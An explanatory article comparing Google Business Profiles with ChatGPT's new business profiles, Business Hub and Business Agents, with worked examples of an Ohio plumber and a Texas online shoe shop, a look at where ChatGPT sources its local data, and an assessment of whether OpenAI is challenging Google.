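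Google has been slower to introduce an agent that answers customers from a Business Profile. Search Engine Roundtable reported that a messages button appeared in the profile dashboard for a few hours one Thursday morning, with a section for chats "Handled by your AI agent". Google then removed the button, presumably because it had been released by accident.

Google offered retailers a chat agent before OpenAI did. In January 2026 it introduced an agent for Search, also named Business Agent, that let shoppers chat with companies such as Lowe's and Reebok. Retailers set it up through Merchant Center, so it doesn't require a Business Profile.

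### The two profiles side by side

| Function | Google Business Profile | ChatGPT business profile |
|---|---|---|
| Online-only shops | Not eligible | Eligible, subject to OpenAI's checks |
| Shops and restaurants | Eligible | Only existing US listings at launch; OpenAI's help article of 1 December adds some elsewhere |
| Proof required | A method Google chooses, such as a video of the premises | Control of a phone, email, domain or Shopify store, then an identity check |
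| Where customers find it | Google Search and Maps | ChatGPT's answers |
| Reviews | Customers write them and the owner can reply | OpenAI has announced no review tool |
| Photos | The owner and customers can add them | The owner can add a profile picture and cover image |
| Offers and news | The owner can publish posts | OpenAI has announced no equivalent |
| Products | Shops can show what they stock in store | Retailers can send a product feed |
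| Figures | Views, searches, calls, bookings, directions, clicks and messages | Mentions, profile views, clicks and up to five topics |
| AI agent for customers | Seen briefly in a pilot | Business Agent, for eligible US online businesses |
| Price | Free | Free so far |

Most of Google's extra functions are for customers who plan to visit or call a business. Directions, for example, help a restaurant but not a shop with no physical location. ChatGPT's extra functions mainly help people choose products, so either profile could be better, depending on the business.

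### A plumber in Ohio

Google lets some businesses that travel to their customers, such as plumbers, have a profile without showing an address. A plumber who works from home could verify his business by filming the street sign outside his house, his tools, and himself unlocking a van with the firm's name on it. Google says it takes up to five business days to review the video.

When a pipe bursts in a nearby house, the owner searches Google for an emergency plumber, sees three firms on a map with their reviews, and taps a button to call one. She may never visit a website. If she calls our plumber, his performance report can include the call.

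Google's newer AI features use the same profile. Ask Maps, which answers questions in Google Maps, can handle requests with several conditions. Search Engine Journal's *Google Ask Maps Updates* gives the example of someone who needs a 24-hour locksmith to get into a car right now. A plumber who takes emergency calls but lists only office hours could be left out of the answer to a similar request.

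Ask Maps is also starting to find appointments online and phone businesses for customers, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses* on 17 November. The plumber may now get a call from Google's software about a real job, and he could lose that job to someone else if he mistakes the call for a nuisance and hangs up.

ChatGPT offers him less than Google does. He can't have a Business Agent. He can probably claim his listing if ChatGPT already has one, but he may have nothing to claim if it doesn't. OpenAI mentioned only "local stores and restaurants" in the rule it published at launch, so it is unclear how the rule applies to trades.

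Business Hub could also understate how much business ChatGPT brings him, because it reports website clicks but not calls. If a homeowner finds his number in an answer and phones him, the job won't appear in the click count. He should ask new customers how they found him before he concludes that ChatGPT brings him no customers.

A Google Business Profile is the better use of his time. He could claim a ChatGPT listing afterwards, mainly to check that the phone number is right.

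### An online shoe shop

Suppose a Texas shop sells wide-fitting shoes online and has no premises that customers can visit. Google won't give it a Business Profile, however many customers it has.

Google does have a *brand profile* for online retailers, with photos, products, promotions and social media links. But according to Google, only selected retailers can manage one, and customers see it only when they search for the brand by name. The shoe shop most needs to reach customers who don't know it yet, and they won't see its profile when they search for "wide walking shoes".

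ChatGPT suits this shop better. The owner can claim a profile, send a product feed with sizes and prices, and publish an agent to answer questions about fit. A shopper who asks ChatGPT for wide walking shoes under $120 could see one of the shop's products without having heard of the shop.

Google excludes the shop from Business Profiles, but the shop can still appear in Google's ordinary results, send its products to Merchant Center and buy ads. OpenAI puts the profile, the feed and the agent in one place, though that doesn't mean ChatGPT will bring the shop more customers than Google. If the owner later opens a showroom where people can try on shoes, the showroom could have a Google Business Profile.

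### Where ChatGPT gets local business details

ChatGPT showed panels about local businesses before OpenAI launched Business Hub. Near Media's *ChatGPT Local Results Now Feature a Knowledge Panel* describes what its analysts found in the code behind one of them. The pictures came from sites such as Yelp, Wikipedia and the business's own website. The address, hours and ratings seemed to come from several providers, and MapQuest, an online map service, appeared in the code. ChatGPT apparently compared these sources and then wrote a summary.

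The analysts used ChatGPT to help interpret the code, so some of the interpretation may be guesswork. The similarity they noted between the facts and those in a Google Business Profile is weak evidence that the data came from Google, because any two accurate listings of the same business will have the same phone number.

A change made in only one place is better evidence. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Gains Local Knowledge Panels* quotes Brad Brewer, who changed a web address in a Google Business Profile and reported that ChatGPT's version updated too. He concluded that ChatGPT "mirrors" Google's profiles. One edit can't show that this is true for every business or detail, and the new address might have reached ChatGPT through another company that copies Google's data. Still, Brewer's result fits the later account from Nonprofit Tech for Good, which named Google, Bing and Yelp among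 OpenAI's sources.

ChatGPT may not copy Google reliably. When the same article's author opened the panel for his own company, he saw a picture of a building the company had occupied about 20 years earlier, at a different address.

#### Whether a claimed profile overrides other sources

OpenAI says that ChatGPT "may use" the details a business supplies, but doesn't promise that it will. A business's profile and ChatGPT's written answers could also differ. If a plumber corrects his hours in Business Hub, his profile may show the new hours while ChatGPT takes the old ones from a directory when someone asks whether he works on Sundays.

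Google doesn't give owners complete control either. Even after an owner has verified a business, Google updates its profile from sources such as user reports and licensed content. But Google has a documented process for managing those updates, while OpenAI has not explained which source takes priority in ChatGPT.

An owner can test this when a detail changes. Suppose the plumber starts working on Sundays. He could update Business Hub first, wait a few days, and ask ChatGPT about his Sunday hours in several new chats. Then he could update Google and his website and ask again. If ChatGPT gives the new hours only after the second update, the claimed profile probably didn't override the other sources. Plumbers in several towns would have to try this before the result meant much.

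Until someone does, it makes sense for local businesses to keep their Google profiles correct even if they care mostly about ChatGPT.

### The case that OpenAI is challenging Google

On launch day, Gulf News ran the headline "ChatGPT takes on Google with new business profiles". The main reason to take this challenge seriously is the size of ChatGPT's audience, which OpenAI put at 1.2 billion people a week. Few companies could offer businesses a free listing with such a large potential audience.

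Some of those people already use ChatGPT to choose local businesses, as OpenTable's 190,000 diners in September suggest. A Yext survey circulating by 20 November found that 36.7% of consumers in Britain had used AI to look for something local in the past month. Yext sells software for managing listings, so it benefits if businesses worry about this. The figure also covers AI in general, so some of those consumers may have been using Google's.

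Business Hub also gives owners figures that only OpenAI has. Sterling points out that this is the first data OpenAI has offered businesses outside advertising, although he calls it "pretty thin". He thinks claiming a profile is probably worthwhile and suspects it will improve visibility somewhat, which OpenAI has not promised.

OpenAI's Business Agents challenge Google more directly than ChatGPT profiles do. With an agent, a small online shop can answer customers' questions in ChatGPT while they decide what to buy, whereas Google's agent for Business Profiles has so far appeared only briefly. OpenAI's advantage is smaller for retailers that can use Google's agent in Search.

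### The case that it is not a challenge yet

Search still sends the most popular websites 28 times as many visitors as AI chatbots do, according to Similarweb's September estimates. The ratio could be quite different for a small business such as a plumber, but it would have to be far lower for ChatGPT to catch up.

Google has also had two decades to collect listings and reviews. Businesses had claimed 4 million listings by April 2010, five years after Google launched the service. There is no public count of claimed ChatGPT profiles, which are less than a month old. ChatGPT can show a map and ratings with some local answers, but OpenAI hasn't announced a way for customers to review a business on its profile. People also don't use ChatGPT to navigate to a business while driving.

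Independent businesses have a further reason not to depend on ChatGPT. In October, MobileSyrup's *ChatGPT regularly ignores small Canadian businesses in searches* (2026) covered a study in which AI searches for places to shop, eat or get specialist services named independent businesses less than half the time. The study came out before Business Hub, but OpenAI says claiming a profile doesn't guarantee that a business will appear in ChatGPT's answers, so a business could complete its profile and still be left out.

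Google is also adding AI to a service that local businesses already use, so the plumber doesn't need a new account for Ask Maps to recommend or phone him. Few people seem to know about Ask Maps, though. Sterling and his colleague Mike Blumenthal discussed this problem in Near Media's podcast episode *ChatGPT's New Business Profiles, Google's Silent Review Bans & the War on Scrapers* (2026), where they also tested the new ChatGPT profiles against Google's and Apple's.

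So OpenAI isn't much of a competitor to Google for local trades yet. It is a stronger competitor for online shops, but there it competes more with Google's search results, shopping listings and ads than with Business Profiles.

OpenAI would probably find Google's reviews hardest to match. It could license reviews from a company such as Yelp, but Google's come from people who were already using Maps, while a new service has to persuade customers to start writing them. However, businesses that rely on Google reviews are vulnerable when Google changes the rules. The same podcast episode covers Google's unannounced ban on reviews of heating and air-conditioning companies.

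OpenAI may also depend on Google for some of its local information. Near Media's analysts describe how Google is restricting access to its results to stop scrapers, programs that copy web pages automatically. Nobody has shown that OpenAI gets local details from scraped Google results. But if some of its suppliers scrape Google, ChatGPT's listings could become less accurate as Google blocks those suppliers, and OpenAI would have more reason to rely on what owners enter in Business Hub.
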